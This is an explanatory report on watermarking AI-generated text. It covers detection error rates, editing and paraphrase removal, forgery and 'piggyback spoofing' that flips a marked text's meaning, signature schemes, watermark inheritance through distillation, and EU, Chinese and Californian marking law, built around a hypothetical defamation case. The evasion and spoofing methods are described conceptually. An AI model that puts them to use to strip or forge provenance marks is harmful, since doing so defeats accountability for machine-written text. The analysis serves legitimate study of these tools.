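Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, studied editing mathematically. They treat an edited text as a mixture in which some positions still carry the watermark and the rest are unrelated to the key. In a text of *n* tokens, the surviving share shrinks in proportion to n^(−p), so a larger *p* means heavier editing. The model's freedom to choose, measured as the probability that the next token is something other than its first choice, shrinks in proportion to n^(−q).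 For a version of textGrain with a fixed design and entropy budget, detection is possible in very long texts when

p + q < 1/2

For Aaronson's scheme, the condition is

p + q/2 < 1/2

The two conditions are the same when *q* is zero. When the text is predictable, *q* counts fully against textGrain but only half as much against Aaronson's scheme. Heavy editing of predictable text can therefore make a textGrain watermark undetectable by any test while Aaronson's remains detectable. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee attribute this difference to how OpenAI built textGrain. They construct another watermark that preserves the same amount of randomness and stays detectable in a case where textGrain does not. Their theorems describe how detection changes as texts grow without limit, so they don't show which method would do better on a 200-token profile.

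Nemecek and colleagues cite a 2023 theorem by Zhang, Edelman and colleagues that limits what better watermark design can achieve. It shows that an attacker who can judge the quality of a text and generate rewrites of it can remove any watermark that leaves quality intact. The theorem depends on those two assumptions, and it doesn't show that removal is quick or cheap, or that a particular tool works. After Anthropic announced its watermark, a program advertised as able to remove it received more than 10,000 endorsements on the software site GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

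The theorem rules out a watermark that would always catch a capable and determined person. Text that people copy and paste unchanged is easier to detect, and Li told 樊 that textGrain can at present guard mainly against this kind of careless misuse.

### How many flags are correct?

To judge how likely it is that a flagged essay really carries a watermark, a teacher has to consider how common watermarked essays are, as well as the detection rate. The detection rate alone isn't enough because it describes only essays that carry a watermark.

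Suppose a school tests 1,000 essays with a detector that finds 80% of watermarked texts and wrongly flags 1% of unmarked ones. If 100 essays carry the watermark, the detector flags 80 of them and 9 of the other 900, so about 90% of its flags are correct. If only 10 essays carry the watermark, it flags 8 of them and about 10 of the other 990, so fewer than half of its flags are correct, even though its error rates are the same.

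The table also includes the case where students have changed a quarter of the words, using the 17% detection rate OpenAI measured for textGrain.

| Marked essays among 1,000 | Detection rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 80 | 9 | 90% |
| 10 | 80% | 8 | about 10 | 45% |
| 100 | 17% | 17 | 9 | 65% |
| 10 | 17% | about 2 | about 10 | 15% |

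A stricter threshold would reduce the number of wrong flags. If the scores again follow a bell curve with a constant spread, lowering the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would lower the detection rate from 80% to about 53%. With 10 marked essays among 1,000, the detector would flag about five of them and one unmarked essay, so roughly 84% of flags would be correct. However, the school would miss nearly half of the marked essays. A school that intends to punish people based on a flag should presumably accept that trade-off, but a researcher estimating how much AI text is on the web might not.

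The probability that a flagged text is watermarked also depends on other evidence. With an 80% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate, a flag multiplies the odds of a watermark by 80. If 10 of 1,000 screened essays are watermarked and nothing else is known about a flagged essay, the probability that it is watermarked is only about 45%. But if the news company's records show that the editor opened the provider's chatbot an hour before filing the profile of Reyes, the odds were already high before the test, and a flag could raise the probability close to certainty.

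All this assumes that wrong flags happen by chance. A false-positive rate does not include the possibility that someone forged the watermark.

### When a person and a model both write

The figures so far describe texts that are either marked throughout or not marked at all, but many people use a model to improve something they have written themselves. Anthropic says its key can estimate how likely it is that a text was "partly written by Claude". "Partly" covers both a student who had Claude write an entire essay and one who asked for help with a few sentences.

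Proofreading usually leaves a weak signal because the model generates few of the words. If the student asks for a smoother style, the model generates many more and the signal becomes stronger. Li told 樊 that the test measures only the statistical relation between the tokens and the key. It can't identify which sentences contain the important ideas, so it can't distinguish a polished human essay from one the model composed.

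Translation widens the gap between wording and authorship even further. According to the newsletter God of Prompt, Anthropic has confirmed that a translation by Claude carries the watermark, since Claude chooses every word in it. Suppose the editor found a false report about Reyes on a Spanish-language website and asked the model to translate it. The profile could carry a strong watermark even though the model had faithfully translated somebody else's accusation. If the model instead invented the conviction and the editor then thoroughly rewrote the profile, the watermark might disappear while the invented claim remained.

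When a detector flags a human essay that a model has polished, the flag is statistically a true positive, because the watermark is there. A teacher who concludes from the flag that the student didn't write the essay is making a mistake that the advertised error rate does not cover. Nemecek and colleagues found few published error rates for mixed text, and no company has measured how often its deployed detector flags human writing that its model has edited. Google's detector can return "uncertain" as well as a positive or negative result, which helps with borderline scores but does not show what the writer and the model each contributed.

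Suppose the model wrote 100 of the 1,000 essays, polished 200 that students had written, and was not used for the other 700. If the detector flags 80% of the first group and half of the second, it will flag 80 and 100 essays, plus 7 from the third by mistake. The watermark would be present in 180 of the 187 flagged essays, or 96%, but the model would have written only 80 of them, or 43%. The 50% rate for polished essays is made up, because nobody has published the real one.

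### What follows when the detector finds nothing?

A negative result is useful only if the detector would probably have found a watermark had the model written the text. Suppose a teacher is checking a student's essay that has an even chance of containing a watermark. With 80% detection and a 1% false-positive rate, a negative result lowers that chance from 50% to about 17%. If the student has changed a quarter of the words and the detection rate is 17%, it lowers the chance only to about 46%. The teacher usually can't tell how much the student edited.

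Even a perfect detector would cover only one company's marked output. It can't detect a watermark made with another provider's key, and a model that someone runs at home may not add one. Coverage within one company is incomplete too. OpenAI planned to add textGrain by default to eligible ChatGPT text in the European Union but left it off by default elsewhere, and customers who use its programming interface have to switch it on. Anthropic's watermark applies to Claude models released after 2 August 2026, so text from earlier models may have none. OpenAI similarly warns on its help page that an image or audio file in which its checker detects no signal may predate the system or come from an unsupported product.

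A negative result therefore can't prove that a student wrote her own essay, or that the provider's model did not write the sentence about Reyes. That sentence is too short to test, and the profile around it may have lost its watermark during editing.

### Who bears the cost of a mistake

A wrong flag mostly harms the person accused. A student may face a failing mark or a disciplinary hearing, and will find it hard to prove that they did not use a model. Earlier drafts may help, but not everyone keeps them. The student usually can't repeat the test either, because the provider controls access to the detector.

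Even a low error rate affects many people when an institution tests everything. If a university checks 100,000 unmarked essays a year at a false-positive rate of 1%, it will wrongly flag about 1,000. At the same rate, a student who submits 20 essays written without a model has about an 18% chance of at least one wrong flag if the errors are independent. OpenAI raised the problem of scale in 2024 when it explained why it had not released an earlier watermark.

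At the time, OpenAI also worried that detection would affect people writing in a second language more than others. The best-known evidence for this bias comes from style classifiers. Nemecek and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, which found that these tools flagged non-native English writers more often. Style classifiers tend to treat predictable prose as machine-written, and people with a limited vocabulary may write more predictably. A watermark detector checks for a relation between the words and a secret key, so a plain style does not by itself make a person more likely to be flagged.

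Watermark checks can still be unfair to second-language writers. These writers may rely more on a model to correct or translate their work, which puts a genuine watermark into text whose ideas are their own. A school that treats every watermark as evidence of cheating would then accuse them more often, even if the detector made no statistical errors. Performance also varies by language. Nemecek and colleagues cite evaluations in which text quality and detectability both varied across 11 languages, and Li told 樊 that OpenAI would have to readjust textGrain's settings for Chinese.

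The poor reputation of style classifiers is partly out of date. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial classifiers and one open-source model on a large collection of human and AI-written text. The commercial classifiers did better than the open-source model, and one of them, Pangram, had false-positive and false-negative rates near zero. Its accuracy largely held on passages of fewer than 50 words and on text run through tools designed to disguise AI writing, while the other detectors became less consistent. Pangram was the only detector that could keep false positives to 0.5% or less without missing much more AI-written text.

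So a good classifier may outperform a watermark detector on short passages. But Jabarian and Imas measured those error rates only on the texts they collected. The rate could be higher for one group of writers even if the average is low, and future models may write differently from the ones tested. A classifier also has no key that would connect a text to a particular provider, and the news company would need that connection in a dispute over Reyes.

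A missed watermark hurts whoever needed the evidence but not the provider, which runs the test. If the detector finds nothing in the profile, the news company loses support for its claim that the provider shares the blame, and Reyes may lose a possible defendant.

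## Can an attribution hold up when someone disputes it?

If Reyes sues, the provider might falsely deny that its model wrote the profile. Or the news company might falsely blame the provider's model, perhaps because the editor made up the accusation in the profile and wants someone else to be held liable. In both cases, one party has a reason to mislead the court, and the published error rates of watermark detectors do not account for deliberate deception.

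A provider that holds the only key for detecting its watermark is well placed to deny that its model wrote a disputed text. In *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, Fairoze, Garg and colleagues imagine a company in court over inappropriate text and argue that nobody can reasonably ask the company whether the text carries its watermark. The company could say it found no watermark, and this would be believable because detectors miss many watermarked texts anyway.

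*PVMark* (Duan, Xiang and Zhang, 2025) proposes a partial remedy. The provider keeps its key secret but supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows, without revealing the key, that it ran the detector correctly. The provider could then no longer misreport the detector's result. The proof would not show who wrote a high-scoring text, so it does not address forgery.

### Why a low false-positive rate does not rule out forgery

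Researchers have shown that watermarks from some schemes can be forged, so a text may carry a provider's watermark even though the provider's model did not write it.

Watermark designers usually promise soundness, which means that the detector will almost never flag text written independently of the key. In *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026) point out that this guarantee does not cover anyone who has seen the provider's marked text or tested passages on its detector. Soundness therefore doesn't measure how hard the watermark is to forge, just as the odds of a stranger's handwriting matching a bank customer's signature by chance don't measure how hard the signature is to copy. Soundness is enough for a company that only wants to keep its own model's output out of its training data, since a few mistakes do little harm. A court needs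 a stronger guarantee, because anyone with an account can collect marked text and try to imitate it.

A flag can be much weaker evidence if the mark could have been forged. Suppose that, if the model did not write the profile, there is a 10% chance that someone has forged the mark. A detector with 80% detection and a 1% false-positive rate would then flag such a profile about 10.9% of the time, and a flag would multiply the odds that the model wrote it by only about 7, instead of 80 without forgery. Cutting the false-positive rate to one in a million would raise the multiplier only to 8. The 10% is invented and seems far too high for a builder's profile on a trade site, but it may not be for a fake statement that could damage a politician in the week before an election.

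Soundness also protects honest people less than it seems to, because it covers only text that is independent of the key. If someone reads a chatbot's answer and then writes their own version, that version is no longer independent. Lin and colleagues add that, as marked text spreads, even writing by people who use no model may correlate with a key.

### A complete record as the standard

In *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models*, Song and Shahabi (2025) describe perfect attribution, then ask how close a watermark can come to it. Their ideal mechanism has a ledger of every prompt and response, which the provider can add to but never delete from. An attribution function checks a piece of text against the ledger and returns 1 if the text is attributable to the provider and 0 if it isn't. Only text in the ledger can get a 1. A more tolerant version also accepts text that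 is close to a ledger entry, by a measure the designer states in advance.

Being in the ledger is not enough, however. A user can type "copy:" followed by a page of *The Hobbit*, and the page will then be in the ledger as the model's response. Song and Shahabi therefore require attribution soundness. For any text *y* that someone fixes before the ledger begins,

Pr[R(*y*) = 1] ≤ negl(λ)

Here R is the attribution function, and λ sets the strength of the cryptography. The right-hand side shrinks faster than 1/λ, 1/λ² or any other such power as λ grows. The limit has to hold even if somebody submits a large but feasible number of prompts to try to plant *y* in the ledger. To meet this limit, the function must reject passages that the model was nearly certain to write, given the prompt.

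That rule works sensibly if the editor pasted in a finished accusation and asked the model to repeat it. The sentence about Reyes would be in the ledger, but the function would not attribute it to the provider. The rule works less well if the model had learned a false story so thoroughly that it answered almost any question about Reyes with the fraud conviction. The sentence would then be too predictable to attribute, although a court might regard this as the worst case for the provider. This happens because Song and Shahabi treat attribution as a claim of ownership, which should be exclusive, whereas more than one party can be to blame. A court would do better to read the ledger entry itself, including the prompt.

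Song and Shahabi accept that the ledger is unsuitable for real use because it puts privacy at risk, some business services promise to store nothing, and a public version would need constant updating. A watermark replaces the ledger with a key that the provider fixes before the first conversation. Song and Shahabi call a watermark faithful if its detector gives the same answer as the ideal function except with negligible probability, even when someone tries to make them differ.

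Existing constructions achieve this for a "uniform" language model, which chooses every bit by a fair coin toss and so writes gibberish. Real language is partly predictable, which disturbs the embedded signal. The detector has to tolerate this disturbance, so it can accept texts that the ideal function would reject.

Commercial watermarks are further from the ideal. Their detectors miss some unedited responses, all of which a ledger would recognise, and return only a score, not the matching response that a ledger could produce for comparison. Commercial watermarks come closest to the ideal on planted text, because a copy carries almost no mark.

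### One inserted "not"

Suppose the model wrote a fair profile that included the sentence "Reyes has paid her subcontractors on time", and somebody inserted "not" after "has". With SynthID-Text, the edit affects only the scores of the new word and the next four tokens, so in a 200-token profile, 196 of the resulting 201 tokens keep their original scores. The detector would almost certainly give the same result. That result would correctly attribute nearly all the words to the provider's model, but the damaging claim would have come from the person who made the edit.

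In what researchers call piggyback spoofing, someone changes the meaning of a model's watermarked text but leaves the watermark detectable. *Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) gives an example in which a tribute becomes a harsh critique. The altered text still scored 0.85, meaning that 85% of its words were on the green list, the set of words the watermark favors.

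A watermark that survives editing will also survive tampering. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by putting two signals into every token. The first depends only on the token just before it, so a single edit barely weakens it. The second depends on all the preceding text, so a single edit destroys it from that point on. The detector returns "Intact" if both signals are strong, "Tampered" if only the first signal is strong, and "No-Watermark" if the first signal is weak.

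Feng and colleagues tested the method on two small open models, with 500 texts for each combination of model and prompt collection. At a 1% false-alarm rate, its detection rate for tampering was over 66 percentage points higher than that of the best single-signal watermark.

A verdict of "Tampered" would help a provider blamed for the inserted "not". But correcting the spelling of a street name could produce the same verdict. If the model invented the fraud conviction and the editor changed only a comma, the provider could still point out that somebody had altered the text. To decide who was responsible, the court would need to see what the model originally wrote.

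### Signatures that tolerate small changes

Lin and colleagues try to make a watermark that survives edits and also resists forgery. In their definition, the detector should accept a text if and only if it is close to a response that the provider's model really gave:

Ver(ζ) = 1 ⇔ Φ(ζ, *y*) = 1 for some genuine response *y*

Ver is the detector, ζ is the disputed text, and Φ is a test that returns 1 when two texts are close. The "if" half is robustness, meaning nobody can remove the mark with small changes. The "only if" half is unforgeability, meaning nobody can produce a text that the detector accepts but that is far from every genuine response. Unlike soundness, both must hold against an attacker who has collected marked responses and can use the detector.

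A digital signature provides the protection against forgery. The signer uses a secret key to calculate a number from a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the number belongs to that message. Earlier designs hid the signature of one block of text in the wording of the next. Nobody could forge the mark, but changing a single bit of the signed block broke it. Lin and colleagues replace the ordinary signature with a robust one:

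1. After the model writes a block, the software computes a hash of it, a short summary that later reveals whether another block differs in only a few places.
2. The software signs the hash with the provider's secret key.
3. It hides the hash and the signature in the word choices of the next block.
4. The detector extracts both, checks the signature, and uses the hash to test whether the block in front of it is close to the original.

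Lin and colleagues prove that a successful forger would have to break either the ordinary signature or the hash. A version of the scheme can also reconstruct the original block from an altered one, which they call recoverability. This could matter more in court than the detector's verdict, because a judge could compare the two versions and see, for example, whether the model wrote "has paid" or "has not paid".

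The proven scheme measures closeness by counting changed bits, position by position. Inserting "not", or even a comma, shifts everything after it in the block, so the detector would probably treat the block as far from the original. Replacing one word with its opposite might change few enough bits to pass. Lin and colleagues expect that a version that handles insertions and deletions can be built, but it would presumably accept the inserted "not" as a small edit. They concede that a text can be close to the model's output and still not deserve attribution to the provider, and they doubt that any single measure could capture every such judgement. Their paper contains proofs but no test on a working language model.

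### Marks that anyone can check

Reyes's lawyer would prefer to test the profile without the provider's help. *DHMark* (2026) distinguishes public detection, which lets anyone run the test, from public verifiability, which also requires that the published information not let anyone produce the watermark. If a provider published its secret key, anyone could check for its watermark but could also forge it, so a positive result would not prove where the text came from.

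Public-key watermarks avoid this by using one key to make the mark and another to check it. In Fairoze and colleagues' scheme, the software signs a hash of the model's opening passage, then hides the signature in the text that follows, a bit or two at a time. It has the model generate a short stretch of text, hashes it, and tries again if the hash doesn't match the next part of the signature.

If this test succeeds, the provider can hardly deny that the signed passage came from its system, because only someone with its signing key could have made the mark. It would have to argue that somebody stole the key. The lawyer could also run the test without showing the provider the text, which matters for documents such as a summary of medical records.

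A missing signature is much weaker evidence than a present one. Fairoze and colleagues suggest that a company could refute an accusation by showing that a text lacks its watermark. That would work only if the company watermarked everything its model generated and nobody had removed the watermark, which the researchers acknowledge is easy to do. The scheme guarantees detection only when a long stretch of the output survives word for word, so a few corrections in each paragraph could make the watermark undetectable.

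The signature also requires a long text. It contains 328 bits, or 360 with error correction. At one bit for every 16 characters, 328 bits need about 5,250 characters, or roughly 1,000 tokens, and another setting needed about 2,000. The 200-token profile of Reyes is too short to hold a signature. Generation is slower too. With one bit per stretch of text, each attempt has an even chance of matching, so the software generates about twice as much text as it keeps. Fairoze and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo grade the writing and found no noticeable loss of quality.

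*Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, October 2026) concluded that no cryptographic design was yet robust, fast and publicly verifiable at once. It proposes a compromise in which the provider uses two ordinary watermark keys and publishes one of them. In genuine marked text, the two keys' signals are about equally strong. A forger who relies on the public detector strengthens only the public signal, and the provider can notice the imbalance. In the paper's experiments, this check caught most forgeries of this kind.

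The compromise would protect a provider from false blame better than it would protect Reyes from a false denial. Her lawyer could run the public test and find the mark. The provider could then reply that its private key showed signs of tampering, and she could not check the claim.

### Marks that pass from one model to another

A watermark can also point to the wrong system even when no one has forged it. Companies often train a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", a process called distillation. If the teacher's outputs are watermarked, the student may learn some of the watermark's statistical preferences.

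At Meta, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026, *TextSeal*) tested whether a watermark passes from a teacher model to students trained on its output. The 14-billion-parameter teacher wrote worked solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems four times, once with each of three watermarks (Meta's TextSeal, SynthID-Text and Aaronson's scheme) and once with none. The researchers kept between about 2,000 and 2,400 good solutions from each set and trained 3-billion-parameter students on them. Then they fed each student its training solutions, recorded which token it predicted as most likely at every step, and scored those predictions with the teacher's watermark key. All three watermarks had clearly passed to the students. For TextSeal, the probability of so strong a result by chance was about 4 in 10¹¹⁰.

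This is good evidence that a provider could detect unauthorised copying of its model, but it doesn't show that a student's everyday writing would trigger its detector. Sander and colleagues scored between 1.4 and 2.2 million predictions for each watermark, all on text the student had trained on. A 200-token profile on a new subject would contain far less evidence.

Still, the news company might have used a cheap model that another firm had trained on the provider's outputs. Even a faint inherited mark could count against the provider, although its own model never received the editor's request. A signature would be harder to inherit, because the other firm's model would have to reproduce almost exactly both a signed passage and the text that hides its signature. If it did, the match would show that the words first came from the provider's model, even though the other firm's model had repeated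 them.

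## What do the laws on marking AI text require?

Providers used to decide for themselves whether to watermark their models' text. The European Union has required some form of marking since 2 August 2026, when Article 50 of the AI Act began to apply. ai-act-law.eu's *Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* reproduces the article. Article 50(2) requires providers to mark their systems' output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated. Article 50(4) requires deployers to tell readers when AI has written or altered certain published text on matters of public interest.

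Much of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. If the site that published the profile of Reyes aims its articles partly at readers in the Union, the company behind it is a deployer. The editor is not a separate deployer, because employees act under the company's authority. The company that offers the chatbot is the provider, wherever it is based. If it built the chatbot on another firm's model, it can rely on that firm's watermark but must still show that the watermark complies.

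An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, gave providers until 2 December 2026 to mark the output of systems that were on the market before 2 August. Diritto Bancario (2026), an Italian legal publication, describes this as a limited deferral for providers, and the law firm Freshfields confirms in *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) that deployers got no such extension. For four months, then, a publisher could be required to label an article from a system whose provider did not yet have to mark its output.

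National market surveillance authorities enforce the rules. According to *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026), the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. These authorities are forums in Bovens's sense because they can demand an explanation and impose a penalty, but a fine would not compensate Reyes.

### What providers have to mark

According to the European Commission, a provider that marks its output but offers no way to detect the mark has not complied. The provider does not have to keep a full history of where a text came from and who changed it.

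The guidelines exclude single words, captions and other very short outputs, messages that only machines read, and source code, including comments that form an integral part of it. The Commission's stated reason is that the rule exists to protect people from deception, though watermarks also work badly on these outputs.

Article 50(2) exempts systems to the extent that they assist with "standard editing" or do not substantially alter the user's input. The Commission's examples of exempt uses include correcting grammar, light stylistic polishing and translation. Summaries and rewrites that change a text's style, structure and meaning need a mark. If the editor had asked the model to translate a Spanish article accusing Reyes of fraud, the law would not have required a mark on the translation.

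The translation might carry a watermark anyway. Stan (2026), in *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one*, points out that Anthropic's watermark also marks proofread text, which the law exempts. The exception allows this because it removes the duty to mark such text but does not prohibit marking it. Because exempt text can still be marked, a watermark does not show that the law regards a text as AI-generated.

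The European Commission also distinguishes the origin of a text from the identity of its author. Article 50(2) concerns how content was produced, so providers should not process information about its creator to mark it. The marking duty therefore helps link the profile to the model, but not to the editor. A mark or label also should not affect a platform's decision about whether a text is illegal, including whether the sentence about Reyes is defamatory.

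### A responsible person in place of a label

Article 50(4) applies to text that a deployer publishes "with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". The European Commission interprets public interest broadly, to include local politics, law enforcement, consumer safety and economic developments that people might debate. The rule does not cover novels, or a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it. It might not cover a bland profile of a building contractor either, but it probably covers the profile of Reyes, because the invented fraud conviction concerns the justice system and could affect whether people hire her.

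The publisher can still avoid a label if it meets two conditions. A person must have reviewed the text or an editor must have exercised control over it, and a person or organisation must hold editorial responsibility for publishing it. Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. The European Commission says the public should be able to find the responsible party's identity and contact details easily. The law firm Bristows notes that a deployer outside the media has to designate someone for this role.

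So Article 50(4) allows a responsible person in place of a label. A named publisher is more useful to Reyes because an injured person can complain to it, whereas a label shows readers how the text was produced and leaves them to decide how far to trust it. Publishers also have a reasonable case for the exception, since newspapers already answer for agency copy and ghostwritten columns without explaining how each sentence was written. But the exception lets a publisher print an article written entirely by a model without telling anyone, so readers have to trust a review they cannot see.

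The guidelines require the review to include fact-checking at a minimum, and they do not count spell-checks, automated review or cursory approval. The exception no longer applies if another AI system makes substantive changes after the editor signs off. The editor who skimmed the profile of Reyes would not have met the standard for review, so the company should have labelled the profile. The editor would probably have found the mistake by looking for the conviction in court records. The false sentence is therefore some evidence that nobody reviewed the profile properly, although careful fact-checkers miss things too.

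Proving it could be difficult. A voluntary code that accompanies Article 50 asks deployers to identify who holds editorial responsibility and to document how they organise their reviews, but Freshfields notes that the code expressly does not require a record of each review. The guidelines say that a policy alone is not enough, yet an authority that investigated could find a sensible written policy and no record of whether anyone had followed it for this profile.

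The exception also leaves the provider's duty alone. A reviewed article can appear without a label and still contain a watermark.

### The Code of Practice

Article 50 does not tell providers which marking techniques to use, but the same voluntary code does. Six independent experts drew up the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), and the European Commission published it on 10 June. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since judged it adequate. Companies that sign can rely on its measures to demonstrate compliance, while others have to persuade each authority that their own measures are good enough. Signing is not conclusive evidence of compliance, however, and the duties in Article 50 apply whether or not a company signs.

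About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. The European Commission's (2026) list, last updated on 18 November, has 266. Of these, 103 signed the section for providers and 219 signed the section for deployers, so 56 signed both. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

The Code sets different marking rules for "containerised" text, such as a PDF or Word file, and "free-form" text, such as an answer in a chat window. Containerised text needs two layers of marking, an imperceptible watermark and metadata recording that the content is AI-generated. The provider must digitally sign and time-stamp the metadata. The Code does not name C2PA, the standard behind Content Credentials, but IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, says it is the only technology that meets the description of this metadata.

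Free-form text can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough. Bontcheva and colleagues require one in free-form text "longer than 200 tokens", even though it may be less reliable there than in very long text. They exempt "very short text", defined as shorter than 200 tokens, and expect that threshold to fall as methods improve. The profile of Reyes is exactly 200 tokens long, so neither phrase covers it. The threshold applies to the model's output, not to later quotations, so an excerpt from a marked article can still be too short to test.

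Logging is optional. A provider may store its model's outputs and compare disputed text with them, but it can't rely on this alone. Any such log must be limited to outputs, and users must have control over what the provider stores and for how long. Bontcheva and colleagues add that the measure creates no general commitment to retain prompts. This protects users' privacy, but a provider can follow the Code in full and still have no record of what the editor asked for. Metadata about the system is also optional. The Code encourages providers to add their own name, the system's name and the time of generation, and says they "may" include the model's version number.

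### Who gets to use the detector?

Signatories must offer a way to detect every kind of mark they use. They can run an online service, release software, or publish a specification that lets others build a detector. Detection must be free, but a provider with fewer than a million monthly users and substantial running costs may charge a reasonable fee to someone who submits a very large number of requests. Use is always free and unlimited for regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, trusted flaggers (organisations with official status for reporting illegal content), independent researchers, educational and research institutions, and civil society organisations.

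If the public may see a system's output, the public must generally be able to use the detector. Bontcheva and colleagues make an exception for watermarks in free-form text, because unreliable results could mislead people. A provider may restrict the detector for these watermarks to "verified expert end-users with a legitimate need", and the Code's examples of such users are much the same groups that get unlimited free use. The restriction is supposed to last only until more reliable methods become standard.

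Under this restriction, the news company in Reyes's dispute can apply for access as a media organisation, but Reyes and her lawyer are not in any of the listed groups. The list is not exhaustive, so the lawyer could argue that a lawsuit is a legitimate need, but the provider would decide whether to agree. A journalist or fact-checker could run the test for her. A school can ask for access as an educational organisation, while a student it accuses of cheating may have to rely on the school's result.

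Several other terms would help in a dispute. On request, the provider must supply a digitally signed copy of the result with a timestamp and a hash of the submitted text, so a court could confirm that the test concerned the same version of the profile. The signature would show who issued the result, but not that the detector had worked correctly. Detectors must also state, as far as technically feasible, whether a result comes from metadata, a watermark or some other technique. The provider must delete the submitted text immediately after the test. If it replaces a detector, the new one must recognise older marks, and if it closes the service, it must hand the detector to the authorities. These last two rules could matter in a case that reaches court years after the text was generated.

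Someone who does not know which model wrote a text would currently have to try each company's detector in turn. By 2 February 2027, signatories must have a way to make their watermark detectors work together. They can adopt a common method for sending queries to the right detector, run a shared detector, place a publicly readable "signpost" in the text that shows which detector to use, or use another solution that achieves a comparable result.

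The choice affects accuracy as well as convenience. If a service sends an unmarked essay to ten detectors, each with a false-positive rate of 1%, and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong flag is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

A signpost would avoid most of these extra errors because it would direct the essay to one detector, or to none. But it would have to survive editing, and someone might forge it.

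### Do current methods meet the Act's four standards?

Article 50(2) requires marking and detection to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable. The European Commission gives each of these terms a separate meaning.

| Standard | Meaning in the guidelines | Difficulty for text watermarks |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The solution detects the provider's marks and lets people distinguish its AI output from other content | Short or predictable text may carry too weak a mark |
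| Reliable | It works accurately under normal conditions on the various kinds of content the system produces | Detection varies with length, subject and language |
| Robust | It still works after common alterations and deliberate attacks | Rewording can remove a mark, and small edits can change the meaning of a marked text |
| Interoperable | Detection works across providers, whichever techniques they use | Each provider has its own keys and detector |

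Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the Commission, compared five kinds of method, including watermarks, metadata, logging and style classifiers. Puccetti judged that they come close to meeting each requirement individually but that none meets all of them. A watermark that survives editing also survives tampering, such as the insertion of a "not". Adding signed metadata does not fully solve this problem, because an attacker can remove the metadata and then alter the watermarked words. None of the methods can be interoperable unless providers cooperate, so Puccetti proposed a central service that would first check for metadata and then send the text to each participating company's detector.

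*Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (Souverain, 2025) compared only watermarking methods and reached a similar conclusion. No approach met all four standards, and researchers had hardly studied what interoperability would mean for language models. Both assessments predate textGrain and Mistral's TextOrca, so they don't show whether those watermarks would meet the standards. However, OpenAI's own editing tests give little reason to think that textGrain is robust.

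The verdicts depend partly on definitions that the Commission had not yet settled. Puccetti counted resistance to forgery under reliability and resistance to editing under robustness, so the conflict between them appeared to be between two of the Act's standards. The guidelines of July 2026 place deliberate attacks under robustness, and Bontcheva and colleagues likewise treat robustness as covering both removing a mark and altering it to misrepresent a text's origin. On this reading, the conflict is within the robustness standard, so a provider can't call its watermark robust just because it is hard to remove.

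A provider can fall short of the four standards without breaking the law, because it has to meet them only "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account the type of content, the cost and the accepted state of the art. The European Commission says feasibility does not depend on how much money a particular company has, and that the state of the art does not necessarily include experimental research. A watermark that disappears when an editor thoroughly rewrites an article could therefore comply today and stop complying once better methods become established.

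The Code requires "low error rates" on varied samples but sets no maximum false-positive rate or minimum detection rate, so a strict detection threshold and a loose one might both be defensible. It has no quantitative measure of effectiveness, only an assessment of whether people can use and understand the results. Until recognised benchmarks exist, signatories test their watermarks against internal benchmarks and industry practice, and authorities can ask for the documentation.

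### China and California

China requires visible labels much more widely. Its Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, require chatbots and AI writing services to display a notice in or near the text they generate. Files must also contain hidden metadata that identifies the provider and gives the content a reference number.

Article 9 of the Measures lets a user ask for text without the visible label. The provider may agree once its user agreement sets out the user's labelling duties and responsibility for how they use the text. The provider must then keep logs, including who received the text, for at least six months. Visible labelling becomes the user's job, because they must still declare AI content when publishing it online.

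China and the EU both sometimes accept a responsible party in place of a label, but they make that party known to different people. Under the EU exception, the public should be able to find out who holds editorial responsibility, but nobody has to record who typed the prompt. In China, the provider keeps a log of the recipient, which the public cannot see. If the editor copied the profile out of a chat window, the metadata would be lost and that log might be the only link to the news company. Reyes would have to act quickly, because the provider could delete the log after six months.

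California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942), passed in 2024, does not cover text. It requires providers whose systems have more than a million monthly users to offer a free detection tool and to embed hidden disclosures in images, video and audio. Each disclosure must include the system's name and version number, which the EU's Code leaves optional. If the news site had illustrated its profile with an AI-generated picture of Reyes, California's law would cover the picture but not the written accusation.

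## Who can check a provider's claims about its watermark?

Providers choose their own watermarks, test them and tell the public what they found. In August 2026, thousands of people argued online about whether to believe one provider, Anthropic. According to Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text*, Anthropic had announced on 11 August that every Claude model released after 2 August would watermark its text. The watermark is applied by the model itself, so it appears in text from the Claude app, the API and other companies' cloud services. Users can't turn it off. Anthropic introduced it to comply with EU law but applies it worldwide because, it said, it did not yet have "a durable way to scope it by region".

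Nemecek and colleagues reviewed press coverage and online threads and found four recurring objections. Users said that the watermark made the text worse, especially code, and that it secretly identified them. Some said it was useless because anyone could remove it, while others said nobody could escape it. Published tests contradict both claims about removal, since light editing usually leaves some of a watermark in place and thorough rewriting removes it. Nemecek and colleagues did not count how many people held each view.

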